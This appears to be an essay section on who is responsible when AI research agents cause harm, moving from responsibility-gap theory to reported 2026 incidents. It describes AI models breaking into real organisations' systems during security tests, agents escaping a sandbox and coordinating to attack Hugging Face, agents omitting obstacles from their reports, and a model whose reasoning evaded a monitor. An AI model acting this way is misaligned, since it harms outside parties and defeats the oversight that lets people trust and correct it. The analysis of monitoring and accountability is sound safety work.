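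Traditional ideas of responsibility fit machines that learn less well. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also could not have prevented all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

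Matthias's argument depends only on developers being unable to predict what their machines will do. It therefore applies to today's research agents, because their developers cannot predict what an agent will do in the thirtieth hour of a task. Most of these agents differ somewhat from the machines Matthias had in mind, since they do not update their weights while they work.

A footnote in the same paper suggests the start of a reply, which is that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such a lift without a proper warning. Matthias sets this point aside, partly because there may have been no safer system to sell. In research there usually is a safer option, because a team can give an agent fewer permissions, cut off its internet access or watch it more closely, and people fully control that choice. Matthias also says that statistics don't help, because knowing that 97% of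 lifts work well does not guarantee that any particular one will. That seems too strict. A hospital that knows one scan in a thousand will be misread can't say which one, but we still expect it to arrange second readings.

The reply fails when people took every reasonable precaution and harm followed anyway. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, though somebody can still have a duty to explain what happened and pay for the damage. Matthias has since looked for solutions of this kind. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposes five criteria for a purely legal form of responsibility that avoids the question of whether machines have minds. By 2023, according to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias thought closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

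### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worries that blame can fall on someone who does not deserve all of it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation.

In 1979 operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. A valve had jammed open, and the control room did not directly display the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but newspapers blamed human error.

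Elish's other main case is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they misread the situation. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. For decades, US aviation rules have made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even as computers took over most of the flying. arXiv similarly makes every author responsible for everything in a paper, however they generated it.

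One reply is that the operators did make mistakes, and that people who expect no blame have less reason to be careful. Another comes from Elish, who describes a case in which lawsuits targeted the manufacturer instead of the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents were investigated for months before they were publicized. A crumple zone, in which operators absorb the blame for a system's failure, is therefore avoidable. Much depends on what the operator could see and whether anyone investigates before the public decides who is to blame.

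### Less praise, the same blame

The third argument, from Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), is that people can deserve blame just for being careless, but credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice. If a language model supplies the skill, its user has a weaker claim to praise for a good text, but is as much to blame for carelessly publishing a bad one as they would be without the model.

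Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested whether the public agrees. They asked 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore about Robin, an invented character who publishes a blog post after only skimming it. The post turns out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Robin wrote it unaided, with a standard language model, or with one trained on Robin's own earlier writing. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

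Robin received less credit when using the standard model than when working unaided, by 19 points in Britain, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. A programming error spoiled the unaided condition in Singapore, so the same comparison could not be made there. Blame did not fall significantly anywhere, and in Britain it rose by 11 points.

With the personalised model, Robin regained most of the lost credit. The rating came within four to seven points of the unaided one, a difference that could be chance. In China, though, the personalised model had no clear advantage over the standard one. People seem to give credit for work a person did before the AI started. If so, Ben could expect some credit for the scoring script he wrote for the leaf-disease project, even though the agent found the recipe.

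The experiment provides less evidence about blame, because Robin was careless in every version of the story. It did not test how harshly people would judge someone who checked the post thoroughly and still missed an error. By Porsdam Mann and colleagues' reasoning, that person would deserve much less blame, whether or not they had used AI.

### Anthropic's tests on real systems

In 2026, AI systems under test harmed parties outside the research. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

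The models were taking security tests in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the tests. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. In seven test runs, the models went on to attack real systems:

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
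|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the test |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran | Reasoned its way back to believing in a simulation |
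| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually realised its mistake and stopped |

The two companies explained this differently. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the name clash, which it attributes to human oversight, and says the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any model. Anthropic's first report also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure in the models.

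By September Anthropic had changed its mind, having rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also regrets having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own reports.

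Irregular is probably right that most leading models could have broken into a site with such poor security, but they would not all have done so equally often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to real systems. Still, a gap that large suggests that training, which is Anthropic's responsibility, affects how often a model takes harmful actions.

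Both companies can be blamed for carelessness, although neither meant any harm. Nobody at either company foresaw these particular attacks or knew that the connection was open, which might look like a responsibility gap on Matthias's argument, but either company could have checked the connection before starting. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

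Elish's argument applies even though no one was watching the runs live, so there was no operator to take the blame. In its first account, Anthropic faulted the set-up and largely cleared the model. A crumple zone protects a technology in the same way, except that here the company put itself in the operator's place. It wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude to repairs, but it would not help an affected organisation that wanted compensation and needed to know which company had left the connection open.

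### The break-in at Hugging Face

Anthropic had searched for such incidents because of one at OpenAI. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, wrote that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

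California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

OpenAI's responsibility depends largely on what it should have foreseen. Claude had gone through a connection that people left open, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment people had tried to seal. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen that its agents would use a flaw nobody knew about. It could more easily have foreseen that capable agents under pressure to succeed would look for a way out, and live monitoring might have detected hundreds of them cooperating, whichever flaw they used.

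An experiment by Anthropic offers some support for the broader kind of foresight. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Before this training, the model did not behave nearly as badly. So developers can influence this tendency and test for it. But Anthropic ran the experiment after the break-in and modelled some of the simulations on it, so the experiment is weak evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July.

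Responsibility in the two cases divides roughly as follows. The operator here means whoever starts the test runs and ought to be watching them.

| Role | Anthropic's incidents | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic, for models that were reckless in pursuing a task | OpenAI, for agents willing to attack an outside company |
| Evaluator | Irregular, for the name clash; both companies, for the open connection | Apparently OpenAI, for an environment with an undiscovered flaw |
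| Operator | Anthropic and Irregular, for vague limits and no live monitoring | Apparently OpenAI, for how closely it watched the agents |
| Model | Carried out the attacks; cannot pay, apologise or be sued | The same |

The model's row matters for prevention, because developers can retrain a reckless model. The companies still owe just as much to the people they harmed.

### What a supervisor has to be able to see

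Companies whose business is testing AI missed these attacks. A researcher supervising an agent alone has fewer ways to notice a problem and often relies on the agent's own report.

An AI system's report on its own work may leave things out, and omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the reader has no sentence to check. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

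Suppose 6,000 of the 30,000 training photographs in the leaf-disease project fail to load, and the agent trains on the rest without mentioning it. The published accuracy of 90.9% is still correct, because the held-out test set was separate. But Ana and Ben write that their recipe used 30,000 photographs, which is false, and a team that repeats the work with the full collection may get a different result.

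Ana and Ben have to correct the paper in any case. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they could have seen. If a log showed that only 24,000 photographs had loaded and neither of them looked, they were careless. If the agent's summary was the only record, they could not have known, but they had chosen to work without a better one. One line of code that counted the photographs, kept where the agent could not edit it, would have been a good enough record.

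A supervisor therefore needs some evidence that does not come from the agent or its written reasoning. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the old transcripts, one kind that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

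Reading a sample of the records isn't enough when failures are rare. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had attacked real systems. A random 1% sample, about 1,400 transcripts, would have had only a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including any of the six. Irregular says it typically has two or three days to complete thousands of simulations, and that the trouble usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Automatic alarms therefore have to catch most of these failures, and people have to decide what sets them off.

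Some checks also require knowledge that isn't in any log. Cui and colleagues describe a Chinese research group whose AI system wrote that the country's carbon market was about to open. The group's members did not notice that it had already opened in 2021. The same article describes how the economist Zhu Chen has an agent system produce the complete code for every study so that a researcher can rerun the analysis on the original data. Rerunning it would expose an invented number, but not the missing photographs if they failed to load again.

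A supervisor needs to be able to stop the work, and the agent needs a way to stop itself. The early Opus 4.6 had no way to do so. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that a task can be solved, state the task's limits as instructions, and monitor each run so they can end it. OpenAI's researchers already step in during more than half of the longer tasks that agents complete, but a person who steps in only when an agent seems stuck will not discover what it left out.

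Cui and colleagues ask whether it is reasonable to make researchers fully responsible for the output of a system they cannot fully understand. It is reasonable to make them fully responsible for correcting errors, because somebody has to do it and the system can't. It is fair to blame them only if they could have found the problem with reasonable effort, or chose to work without the means of finding it. If a laboratory head sets up the agents and gives a doctoral student an hour to approve 50 results, most of the blame for a bad one belongs to the laboratory head. Resnik and colleagues demand oversight from authors, but that is fair only if employers provide the time and tools for it.

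### Errors in published papers

When an AI-assisted paper turns out to be wrong, the usual remedy is to withdraw it, as OpenAI did with three of its mathematics manuscripts. Journals can do this quickly if the error is obvious. In February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* retracted a review article three days after publishing it. Its authors had made the figures with Midjourney, an image generator, and one showed a rat with impossible anatomy and meaningless labels.

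The authors had disclosed their use of Midjourney, but the journal still retracted the paper. It was right to do so, since disclosing where a figure came from does not make it accurate. The publisher said that a reviewer had objected to the figures, that the authors had not responded, and that it had failed to act on this in its own process. By that account, the journal could also have prevented the error, although it was the authors who lost the paper.

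Invented references are a much more common problem. Cui and colleagues report on an audit of 2.5 million papers and 111 million references, which found nearly 150,000 references made up by AI in 2025 alone, across four large collections of papers. This is the easiest kind of error to blame on authors, because anyone can check in a minute or two whether a reference exists. But a careful author might read all 2,000 lines of an AI-written program and still miss a subtle mistake. Sanctions would be fairer if they depended on how easy the error was to find.

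Investigating 150,000 invented references at one hour each would take about 75 years of full-time work. Journals could instead have software check every reference before publication and return papers that fail.

More serious errors can have far worse consequences for an institution than a retraction, as the Dana-Farber settlement shows. Nothing in that case suggests that AI made the faulty images, but a laboratory that put an agent's figures in a grant application unchecked would probably find it hard to argue that the agent was to blame.
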